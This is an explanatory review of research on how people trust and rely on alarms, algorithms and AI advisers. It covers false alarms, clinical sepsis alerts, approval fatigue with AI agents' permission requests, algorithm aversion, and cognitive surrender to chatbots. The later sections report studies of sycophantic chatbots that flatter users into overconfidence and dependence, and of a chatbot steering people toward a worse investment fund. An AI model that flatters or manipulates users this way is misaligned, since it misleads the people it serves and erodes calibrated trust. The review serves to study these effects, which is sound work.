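In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; published as a journal article in 2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether each kind of error affects only the response it should. Students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge for failures. The gauge was hard to read, and the students had to do mental arithmetic to tell whether its value was out of range. After practice, they completed 80 trials of 30 seconds each, half of which contained a failure.

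Some students had no aid, and others had an aid that gave spoken alerts. The aid was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Each imperfect aid was right on 60 percent of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Alarms that were true | Silences that were right | Average response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 seconds (same trials, no alarm) |
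| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 0.37 seconds |

Misses affected only how much students relied on the aid when it was silent. Students whose aid was prone to misses responded to its alarms as quickly as those with a perfect aid, but they tracked the target less well, apparently because they were also watching the gauge.

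False alarms affected both responses. Compared with students who had a perfect aid, those with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long to respond to true alarms. They also tracked the target worse, even on trials when the aid stayed silent, although its silence was always right. They were worse at detecting failures than students who had no aid.

It is less clear that these students distrusted the aid when it was silent. It sounded on 72 of 80 trials, so they may have been looking at the gauge early to prepare for an expected alarm. Dixon and colleagues considered this but pointed out that preparation should have made the students faster, and they were slower. Dixon's team also suggested that the frequent alerts were distracting, or that false alarms are so noticeable that they lower trust in the whole system.

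Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested the idea about noticeability in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012). Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3, helped by a system that showed a red cue if it detected the digit and a green cue if it didn't. After each trial, the students learned whether they had been right, so both kinds of system error were easy to notice. In two of the groups, the green cue was right 90 percent of the time. The group whose red cue was right 95 percent of the time gave the green cue weight, but the group whose red cue was right only 75 percent of the time showed no sign of using it. Changing the accuracy of the green cue had no significant effect on how students responded to the red one.

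False alarms seem to make people rely less on a warning system's silence, even when misses are equally visible. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing a danger than of responding needlessly, so any sign that a system is unreliable makes them reluctant to do nothing.

But false alarms are not always the worse error. Schuler describes a 2010 experiment by Nicole Gérard and Dietrich Manzey in which people reacted more strongly to misses than to false alarms. In a 2007 experiment by Christopher Wickens and Angela Colcombe, student pilots did better with a traffic alert that made four false alarms for every miss than with one that made equal numbers of each. Students in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues faced 32 errors of a single kind. Half of all trials contained a failure, and only 56 percent of the false-alarm-prone aid's alarms were correct, so an alarm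 gave students almost no information about whether a failure had occurred.

### The 70 percent figure

Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis estimated that an aid has to be right about 70 percent of the time to help, and people have often treated this figure as a rule of thumb. According to *Separation Management*, a 2012 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons between people with and without an imperfect aid. They usually gave a comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 otherwise. They then fitted a line relating these scores to the percentage of cases in which the aid was right. The line crossed zero at 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77 percent.

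Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with a partly different set of 12 studies and used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their line crossed zero at 65 percent, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 percent. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and without them there would have been no crossing point to estimate. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks.

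A more basic problem with percent correct is that a useless system can score well on it. The system in the 10,000-case example is right 95 percent of the time, but a broken system that never sounded an alarm would be right 99 percent of the time. Dixon and colleagues' two imperfect aids were both right 60 percent of the time but had different effects. In one visual search study in Rein and colleagues' analysis, an aid that was right 75 percent of the time improved performance by more than a standard deviation, although only 23 percent of its alarms were true.

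Percent correct can depend on which cases researchers count. Rein and colleagues wanted to know whether the FAA's Conflict Probe, which predicts when two aircraft will come too close, was accurate enough to help controllers. Its accuracy was well above their threshold if they counted every pair of aircraft for which it had correctly given no alert, but well below it if they counted none of those pairs.

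The value of an aid also depends on how well people perform without it, what other tasks they have, and the consequences of each kind of error. The 70 percent figure is best read as a rough average over a small group of mostly laboratory tasks, so a hospital can't use it to decide whether to install a particular alarm.

### The cry-wolf effect

People who hear many false alarms may respond slowly to true ones or ignore them. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. The slow responses in Dixon and colleagues' experiment are one example. Manzey and colleagues studied the effect in 2014 with a simulated chemical plant. According to Schuler, participants who couldn't check whether an alarm was true ignored many alarms when most were false. When participants could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. But they began to ignore alarms again when their other task became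 more demanding.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) found no such effect in real air traffic control. Their paper, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar data on 495 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Forty-five percent of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28 to 58 percent across centers. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored more true ones or responded more slowly. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, a conference paper on the same research, adds that aircraft came too close no more often at the centers with more false alerts.

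This is probably because controllers don't depend on the alert to discover a conflict. They watch the same aircraft on radar and often changed a plane's course before the alert sounded. When an alert did sound, they could usually judge it for themselves. This fits the results from the simulated chemical plant, where being able to check alarms made people less likely to ignore them.

The field study compared only five facilities, which may have differed in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts. It also can't show what happens when nearly every alert is false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months were false. The paper discusses the cry-wolf effect as a possible consequence but does not measure it.

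Even when false alerts don't cause controllers to miss true ones, they may also do harm by interrupting other work. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert algorithms needed no substantial change, whereas *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) had recommended changing them. Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers count as a bad alert. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) looked at how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded, and estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts at high-altitude centers were a nuisance. An alert can be correct and still be a nuisance if the controller has already dealt with the problem.

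### Graded alarms

An on-off alarm gives the same signal for a case just above the threshold as for an obvious emergency. A graded alarm has several levels, such as "caution" and "urgent." In the 10,000-case example, designers could keep the original threshold for a caution and use the higher one for an urgent alarm. About 83 of 182 urgent alarms (46 percent) would then be true, compared with 12 of 408 cautions (3 percent).

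Users could answer the urgent alarms first, but they might also learn to ignore the cautions. If missing a danger does 100 times as much harm as responding unnecessarily, even a 3 percent chance of danger is worth a response.

The evidence that graded alarms help is thin. In a 1988 experiment by Robert Sorkin and colleagues, as Schuler describes it, a four-level alarm improved on a two-level one only when participants' other task was difficult. The experiment had only six participants, though each completed thousands of trials. In a 2017 study, a graded display didn't make people better at picking out possible enemy submarines on a simulated radar, though it changed where they looked and how readily they reported a target.

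### Clinical AI alerts

Hospitals use AI systems that monitor patients' records and alert staff to possible emergencies. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on 38,455 hospitalizations at a US academic medical center. Sepsis developed in about 7 percent of them. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, of which 843 involved sepsis. It missed another 1,709 hospitalizations that involved sepsis.

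An alert therefore raised the probability of sepsis from about 7 to 12 percent, and the absence of an alert lowered it only to about 5 percent. Many of the correct alerts also added little, since only 183 of them concerned patients who had not received antibiotics in time. Epic, the company that makes the model, has since revised it, so these figures don't describe the current version.

Clinicians who receive many such alerts may develop alert fatigue, meaning they pay less attention to each one. A low response rate isn't enough to show this, because clinicians, like the air traffic controllers, may leave an alert unanswered when they have already acted. To detect alert fatigue, a hospital would need to know how often staff fail to respond to true alerts about patients who still need treatment, and whether this becomes more common as false alerts accumulate. Wong and colleagues measured the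 model's accuracy, not how clinicians responded to it.

### Permission requests from AI agents

AI agents that edit files, run commands or send messages often ask the user's permission before they act. In 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of these requests. The worry is that users who have approved hundreds of harmless requests will stop reading them and approve a harmful one, a problem known as approval fatigue.

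The figure doesn't show how common approval fatigue is. If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and a user approves 930, she may have rejected all 10 harmful requests along with 60 harmless ones, or she may have approved all 10.

Permission requests resemble alarms in that both interrupt people repeatedly, usually about something harmless. But the comparison fails in several ways:

- **What triggers them.** An alarm sounds because the system has found some evidence of danger. An agent may ask permission for every action of a certain type, however safe the particular action is. Such a request is not a false alarm, because it never claimed that anything was wrong.
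- **What inattention does.** If a person ignores an alarm, the danger continues. If she ignores a permission request, the agent usually waits. The risky response is to click "approve," so approving a harmful request corresponds to ignoring a true alarm.
- **What silence means.** A silent alarm suggests that the system has checked and found nothing. An agent that doesn't ask may simply be doing something its settings allow, without any check for danger.
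- **Who decides what is right.** Whether there is a fire doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Whether an agent should delete a folder depends partly on what the user wants, and she may know this better than any detector could.

Laboratory results on false alarms therefore can't predict how many harmful requests users will approve. They apply more directly when a separate system judges each action and intervenes only if it finds signs of danger. Anthropic has introduced a mode for Claude Code in which a classifier does this. The designers of such a classifier have to set a threshold, which again means trading false alarms against misses. Users who see fewer interruptions may also start to treat the lack of one as evidence that the agent's action is safe, which is justified only if the classifier rarely misses harmful actions.

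## Advice from algorithms compared with advice from people

Someone who doubts a machine's answer can fall back on her own judgment, as participants did in most experiments on automation, or ask another person. An investor, for example, can consult a chatbot or a human adviser. Some researchers have found that people avoid advice from algorithms, and others that people favor it over advice from humans. Much of the conflict arises because the researchers asked people to do different things.

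### One controller, two descriptions

Trust in machines is hard to compare with trust in people because machines and people usually perform differently. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, avoided this problem in their pasteurization-plant experiment by describing the same automatic controller as either a machine or another operator.

Participants' beliefs about how trustworthy they seemed to others mattered only when they thought their partner was human. People may therefore choose between human and machine partners for reasons unrelated to which performs better. A new employee might give a task to a colleague to seem cooperative, or ask a chatbot a question to avoid looking ignorant.

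In 2002, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found that students rated an automated aid more favorably than a human one but were more likely to reject the automated aid when making decisions. Nearly 275 students each took part in one of three experiments in which they looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs. Some had help from an automated aid, and others from an aid they believed was human. The students tended to rely on themselves over either aid.

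### The expectation that machines are perfect

Dzindolet and colleagues explained this gap by proposing that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. People therefore rate an automated aid highly before they use it. When it makes errors that violate this expectation, they notice and remember them, and lose trust. A human adviser's errors attract less attention because people expect humans to make some.

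An example with invented numbers shows how the same error can have such different effects. Suppose a user thinks a program is right 99 percent of the time if it works properly, but sees a 10 percent chance that it is faulty and right only half the time. She thinks her human adviser is right 85 percent of the time if competent, but sees a 10 percent chance that the adviser is incompetent and right only half the time. She then sees each make one mistake and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

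| | Program | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy before the mistake | 94% | 82% |
| Chance of being faulty or incompetent, after the mistake | 85% | 27% |
| Expected accuracy after the mistake | 57% | 76% |

The user preferred the program at first and now prefers the human, although both made the same mistake. She updated her beliefs correctly, but she started from the wrong assumption that a working program hardly ever makes mistakes.

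The researchers inferred this expectation to explain the results of their 2002 experiments. A 2003 follow-up by Dzindolet and colleagues provided a better test. People at first considered an automated aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids. If the researchers told them why the aid might make errors, they trusted and relied on it more, as one would expect if the errors had surprised them. The explanation also raised trust in aids that didn't deserve it.

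People can rely on a machine too much without expecting it to be perfect. The students in Skitka's flight simulation underestimated how often their aid was right, yet many still followed its wrong instructions. Expecting perfection may, however, explain why people abandon a machine after an error.

### Algorithm aversion

Since the 1950s, psychologists have known that simple statistical formulas often predict outcomes better than experts do, and that experts tend to resist using them. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this resistance "algorithm aversion", meaning a preference for human judgment, including one's own, over an algorithm that performs better.

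Participants in their five studies made forecasts such as how successful a business student would be. Some participants first saw how well an algorithm's forecasts had turned out, some saw how well a human's had, some saw both, and some saw neither. All then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's. In most of the studies, the human forecaster was the participant.

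Participants who had seen the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than participants who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human. The algorithm was the better choice, and rejecting it is hard to defend for participants who had seen evidence in its favor.

Participants in the 2015 studies saw a series of forecasts, so the studies can't show that one error is enough to make people prefer human judgment. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, however, says people prefer it particularly after seeing "even a single algorithmic error."

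Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake. This could be because people expect algorithms to be perfect, or because they expect humans to improve. Participants thought humans were better than the algorithm at learning from mistakes. If a person's errors will become rarer and a fixed formula's won't, past errors predict the formula's future performance better than the person's. Participants would still have been wrong to choose the human unless the human could improve enough to match the algorithm.

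In 2018, the same researchers reported that letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts reduced algorithm aversion. Participants predicted students' percentile ranks on a math test, knowing that the algorithm's forecasts were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. About a third chose the algorithm over their own forecasts when they could not change its forecasts, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles. In a second study, about 70 percent chose the algorithm whether the limit on adjustments was 2, 5 or 10 percentiles.

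People seem to want some control over the forecast, but not necessarily much. This suits an organization with a good algorithm, because an adjustment of 2 percentiles can't make a forecast worse by more than 2 percentiles. Participants who could adjust the forecasts also performed better, since more of them used the algorithm. But being able to make adjustments might also make people more willing to use a bad algorithm, and small adjustments would do little to correct its errors.

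### How far advice moves an estimate

Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose one forecaster or the other. People often combine advice with their own opinion instead. Psychologists measure how far the advice moves a person's estimate with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person estimates that a jar contains 100 coins, sees advice that it contains 140, and changes her estimate to 120. She has moved halfway toward the advice, so its weight is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had kept her first estimate and 1 if she had adopted the advice. An average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half of the people ignored the advice and the other half adopted it.

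In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore used this measure and found the opposite of algorithm aversion. In one of their experiments, about 200 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, but some thought it came from an algorithm and others from people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 150 pounds and then saw advice of 163 would change their estimate to about 156 if they thought the advice came from an algorithm, and to about 154 if they thought it came from people.

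Logg and colleagues used the term "algorithm appreciation" for people's tendency to rely more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from a person. They found it when people forecast how popular songs would be and how attractive one person would find another. Other researchers, asked to predict the results, expected people to favor human advice. Algorithm appreciation was weaker when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm less weight than other people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

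People can give an algorithm more weight than a human and still give it too little. If a person's errors and the adviser's are independent, and neither tends to be too high or too low, the best weight is

best weight = (person's typical error)² / [(person's typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]

If a person is typically off by 20 pounds and an algorithm by 10, the best weight to give the algorithm's advice is 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8.

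| Weight given to the algorithm | Typical error of the final estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 pounds |
| 0.30 | 14.3 pounds |
| 0.45 | 11.9 pounds |
| 0.80 | 8.9 pounds |
| 1 | 10.0 pounds |

In this example, someone who gives the algorithm a weight of 0.45 does much better than she would alone, but worse than if she fully adopted its advice. People can therefore favor an algorithm over human advisers (algorithm appreciation) and still use it too little (disuse).

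### Why the results differ

The studies of "algorithm aversion" by Dietvorst and colleagues and of "algorithm appreciation" by Logg and colleagues contradict each other less than those names suggest, because the studies differ in three important ways.

- **Experience.** Dietvorst and colleagues found the strongest aversion among people who had seen the algorithm's errors. In the experiment with the photograph, people had seen no errors before they used the advice.
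- **The alternative.** Most participants in the 2015 studies chose between an algorithm and themselves. Logg and colleagues mainly compared an algorithm with other people, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. Some of what researchers call algorithm aversion may be a preference for one's own opinion over anyone else's.
- **The measure.** People who choose an adviser must pick one or the other, but people who have already received advice can use some of it.

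The measure matters because a choice can turn a small difference in opinion into a large difference in behavior. Suppose 100 people rate two advisers on a ten-point scale. Seventy rate the human at 7.5 and the AI system at 7, and the other thirty do the reverse. If they have to choose one, 70 percent will choose the human. If each person is instead given advice from one of the two at random, they may give the human's advice and the AI system's advice almost the same weight.

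The task also matters, but studies differ on how. In 2019, Nicholas Hertz and Eva Wiese found that people preferred machine advisers for analytical tasks and human advisers for social ones. But Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation even for forecasts of romantic attraction. One possible reason for the difference is that Hertz and Wiese asked people to choose an adviser, while Logg and colleagues measured how people used advice they had already received.

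A preference for human advice can also reflect people's opinion of the human adviser. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes research in which people preferred human experts to AI, more strongly in health care than in finance. Participants also trusted medical professionals more than financial professionals. They may have thought equally well of the AI in both fields but had a higher opinion of doctors.

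Human involvement can make advice more appealing without making people think it is better. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment on how customers used investment advice from AI, either alone or with a human involved. Customers were more receptive to the advice when a human was involved, mainly because this gave it more emotional appeal. Rules that require a human in the loop may therefore make customers more receptive to advice even if the human has not improved it.

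### Preferring human advice but using both

If choosing an adviser and using advice are separate decisions, the same people might prefer human advisers but still follow AI advice as much as human advice. Investment experiments can test this directly.

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) describes three experiments with 1,176 people, whose decisions had real financial consequences. Participants received recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. The paper suggests that people were unsure what AI could do until they saw its recommendations.

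The recommendations came from different sources, and ChatGPT's may have been better or better written, so the result doesn't show that people favor advice because it carries an AI label. Participants favored ChatGPT less after they saw how their investments were doing. This resembles the effect of seeing an algorithm perform, but a sensible investment can lose money by chance, so a bad outcome doesn't necessarily mean that the advice was bad.

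In November 2026, Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes reported three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people. According to a Russian news report on the research, *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or from AI, and most chose a human. They then studied the investment options and made a provisional decision. Next, they were randomly assigned advice from a human or an AI adviser and could change the amount they invested. They could win or lose real money.

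Participants gave AI and human advice about the same weight in all three experiments. In one experiment that also examined trust in AI, participants who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but AI advice influenced them no less than it influenced others. According to *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, a Ukrainian report from Ракурс, Musso and Kappes compare this to learning, where someone may prefer to watch a video but learn more from a text.

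The preference for humans may also have been too weak to affect behavior much. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), a conference poster, describes two experiments with 138 and 578 people, which seem to be the first two of the three. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly prefer AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), with 50 meaning no preference. The average in the first experiment was only 56.78. The average weight of advice was 0.43.

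According to the poster, participants who strongly preferred either human or AI advisers gave more weight to advice from the source they preferred. Participants' stated intentions to take advice from each source predicted their behavior better than their preference between the two did. This makes sense because a preference only compares the sources. A person who slightly prefers humans may still fully intend to listen to an AI system if that is what she has.

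These experiments are good evidence that people who mildly prefer human advisers can be just as open to AI advice, but weaker evidence that the same is true of people who strongly dislike AI, since the poster's findings on strong preferences suggest otherwise. The researchers also did not test whether the advice was good, so the results can't show whether following it helped or hurt participants.

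Other studies have reached different conclusions. In a dissertation at the London School of Economics, Roberts measured how much weight 384 people gave to investment advice and found that they favored advice labeled as human, but only when it was to invest less than they had planned. Whether the stakes were high or low made no difference. People may want a human's judgment for some kinds of advice and not care about the source of others, which an overall average would hide.

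*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) found that an AI chatbot and human advisers with a financial incentive to promote a fund both swayed people's choices, but the chatbot did so significantly more. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was clearly better. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people who chose it rose by more than 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share who chose the better one fell by almost 30 points.

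The chatbot's influence was just as strong when participants knew that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. However, the University of Bayreuth (2026) notes in its press release that the investments were fictional, and people might be more careful with their savings. The chatbot's greater influence may come from better arguments rather than from being an AI, so this result doesn't conflict with Musso and Kappes's finding that people gave AI and human advice similar weight.

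BlueSky Thinking's *AI bringing out the worst in humans since 2022* describes an experiment in which people rolled a die and could earn more by misreporting the result. Advice to lie made them more likely to cheat whether it came from a human or from AI, even when they knew it came from AI. Advice to be honest had no effect, regardless of its source.

For companies and regulators, surveys of whether people like or trust AI are therefore a poor guide to how much its advice will influence people, though they may better predict whether people will seek that advice. A bank whose customers say they prefer human advisers may struggle to attract them to an AI service, but it can't assume that customers who use the service will be skeptical of it.

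### Rejected advice and confidence

The weight of advice can also miss some of the advice's influence. Someone who keeps her first estimate after seeing conflicting advice has given the advice a weight of 0, but she may now be less sure of that estimate.

In an experiment with 440 people, published in August 2026, Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld tested how people respond to AI advice that conflicts with their own estimates. As Salvador (2026) describes in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, participants had a short conversation with another player and decided how much money to give that person. They then predicted how much the other player had given them and rated their confidence. Next they saw what they believed was an AI system's estimate, which the researchers had set above or below the participant's own. They then predicted the amount and rated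 their confidence again.

Participants were less confident after seeing the estimate, and the drop was larger among those who rejected it. This may be because moving toward the advice settles the disagreement, while people who reject it still have a contrary opinion to explain away. But every participant received advice, so some of the drop could have come from thinking about the same question twice.

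Losing confidence isn't necessarily harmful, since a person whose first answer was wrong should doubt it. Soleimanof and Neufeld also looked at how well participants' confidence matched their accuracy. When the match was good, 48 percent of people with low confidence moved toward the advice, compared with 14 percent of those with high confidence. When the match was poor, confidence had less effect on whether they took the advice.

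This kind of self-knowledge could help people decide when to listen to advice from a person or an AI system. It would not have helped these participants find better advice, because the supposed AI estimates were not based on their conversations. The experiment also had no human adviser, so it can't show whether disagreement from an AI system lowers confidence more than disagreement from a colleague.

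## Trust in conversational AI

Most of the AI advisers in the experiments so far gave a number, a label or a recommendation on a single kind of question. A chatbot writes fluent sentences, often in the first person, and attempts almost any question. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), the researcher Steven Shaw contrasts chatbots with human experts, who know one field and aren't always available. The article adds that human experts sometimes admit to having no answer, which prompts people to weigh what they hear. If a chatbot rarely admits this, users have to find out its weaknesses for themselves.

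### Social responses to computers

Clifford Nass and his colleagues found in the 1990s that people in some ways treat computers as people. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers, were polite to them and returned their favors. In the politeness experiment, cited in *Can Computers Be Teammates?* (Nass et al., 1996), people rated a computer's performance more favorably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did.

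Nass and Moon argued that anthropomorphism, meaning a sincere belief that the computer is like a person, could not explain these results. In their view, people apply social habits mindlessly, without considering whether they fit. If that is right, reminding users that a chatbot is only a program may do little, because they already know it. The politeness result also suggests that a chatbot that asks users how much they trust it may get ratings that are too high.

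These responses may fade as a technology becomes familiar. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated one of the early "computers are social actors" (CASA) experiments and found no evidence that people still treated desktop computers socially. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) claims that conversational AI revives the effect, which is plausible because a chatbot gives far more social cues than a desktop computer did. But its data are YouTube comments on AI-generated debates and engineering tutorials, and the commenters were not talking to an AI.

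### Humanlike agents after errors

If people forgive errors more readily in humans than in machines, a humanlike machine might lose less trust when it errs. In *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in three experiments. Participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more humanlike agents fell less, especially when participants were more uncertain. When the agents also tried to repair trust as people do, the differences between them largely disappeared.

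Researchers call this slower loss of trust "resilience," which implies an advantage. Resilience does help when a reliable system makes a rare mistake. In these experiments, however, the advice was getting worse, so participants who lost trust more slowly were becoming less well calibrated.

The effect may also not be robust. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (2024) reports a replication in which 60 participants guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advice became less accurate in stages, from always right to always wrong. Trust declined differently for different agents, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. Each participant in the replication worked with all four agents and could compare them, which may have made appearance matter less.

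### Inferring confidence from speed

When someone answers quickly, people usually infer that the person is confident. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) examines whether people make the same inference about machines. Participants watched a person or a machine choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident the agent seemed. The researchers used the same rules to generate both agents' choices and response times.

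According to HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, participants thought agents were more confident when the agents answered quickly or the choice looked easy, even when this inference was unjustified. They also thought a machine was more confident than a person who behaved identically. This gap also appeared in a general knowledge quiz, but was smaller when the agents judged emotions. In the last of seven experiments, Colombatto and Fleming manipulated participants' beliefs about the agents' abilities and traced the gap to those beliefs.

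This suggests that trust in a machine can be circular. A person who assumes an AI system is capable sees it as confident, and may then take that apparent confidence as further evidence that it is right.

None of the agents held a conversation, so it is less clear how people interpret a chatbot's speed. NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* describes research in which brief delays made a chatbot's answers seem more thoughtful and useful. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* reports that the delays changed users' opinions but not how often they prompted the chatbot. The findings are compatible, since an adviser who pauses can seem both less sure and more careful. In either case, users are drawing conclusions from response speed, which may depend only on how busy the servers are.

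### Flattery

In a 1997 study, B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them either praise or neutral feedback. The researchers told some of the praised participants that the praise had nothing to do with their performance. These participants still thought better of the computer and of their own work than those who received neutral feedback, and they responded much like people who believed the praise was sincere.

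In a 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who received flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

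Agreement is poor evidence that an adviser is reliable if the adviser agrees with almost everyone. Suppose a chatbot sides with 90 percent of users who are in the right and 80 percent of those who are in the wrong. If a user has an even chance of being right, the chatbot's support should raise her estimate of that chance only from 50 to 53 percent. The participants' trust seems to have grown for a reason largely unrelated to the quality of the advice. Researchers can't say how excessive that trust was, though, because personal conflicts have no established correct answers to compare the advice with.

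### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. It distinguishes this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem. Shaw and Nave treat automation bias as a set of particular errors, and surrender as a broader tendency to depend on the machine. Their three main experiments and a small online replication included 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials.

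Each participant answered seven questions that each had an appealing wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could open a chat with GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the appealing wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification.

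People who worked alone answered 45.8 percent of the questions correctly. Those with access to the chatbot answered 71.0 percent correctly when the chatbot was right, about 25 percentage points more than people working alone, and 31.5 percent when it was wrong, about 14 points less.

Accounts of how often participants followed the chatbot can differ widely, depending on which trials they count.

| What participants did when the chatbot was wrong | Share | Out of |
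|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | 52.8% | All such trials in the first experiment |
| Followed the wrong answer | 79.8% | Only those trials on which they opened the chat |
| Opened the chat and followed the wrong answer | About 42% | All such trials in the first experiment |
| Followed the wrong answer | 73.2% | Trials with an opened chat, all experiments together |

When the chatbot was right, participants opened it on 54.4 percent of trials and followed it on 92.7 percent of those. Multiplying the two rates gives about 50.4 percent, the share of all trials with a correct chatbot in which participants opened and followed it.

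Even the 42 percent overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones that people tend to give anyway. Participants who worked alone were wrong 54 percent of the time. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure. Assuming participants did as well as the group without AI whenever they left the chat closed, opening it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points when the chatbot was wrong and raised their accuracy by about 46 points when it was right.

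Participants with the chatbot also scored higher on average than those without it, at about 51 percent, even though the chatbot was wrong half of the time. If correct advice had raised scores and wrong advice had lowered them at the same rates as in this study, the chatbot would have helped as long as it was right more than about 36 percent of the time. This depends on the questions being hard, because when people usually answer correctly on their own, correct advice can raise their scores less and wrong advice can lower them more.

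It is also uncertain how many of these participants surrendered in Shaw and Nave's sense. The researchers counted a trial as surrender if the participant followed a wrong answer, and as offloading if the participant overrode it and answered correctly. Someone who followed a wrong answer after thinking over the chatbot's justification and finding it convincing would still count as having surrendered.

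Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers. But they filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so their experience with the chatbot may have affected their ratings.

### Time pressure and incentives

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. Shaw and Nave expected the time limit to make these participants rely more on the chatbot, but they opened it on 49.9 percent of trials, compared with 53.9 percent for participants without a limit. When they opened it and it was wrong, they followed it 72.3 percent of the time, compared with 74.6 percent for those without a limit. Across all the experiments, Shaw and Nave found more surrender under time pressure, but the result was barely statistically significant.

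Time pressure mainly reduced people's accuracy, from 46.9 to 32.6 percent on questions without the chatbot and from 51.9 to 38.9 percent on questions with it. Under time pressure, frequent users of the chatbot still answered 71.3 percent of questions correctly when it was right, but only 12.1 percent when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each question whether they had been right.

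| Accuracy in the third experiment | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Average with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| Incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

Participants with incentives and feedback rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong answers they saw in the chat, compared with 20.0 percent for the others. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Because they received both, the experiment can't show whether the incentives or the feedback helped.

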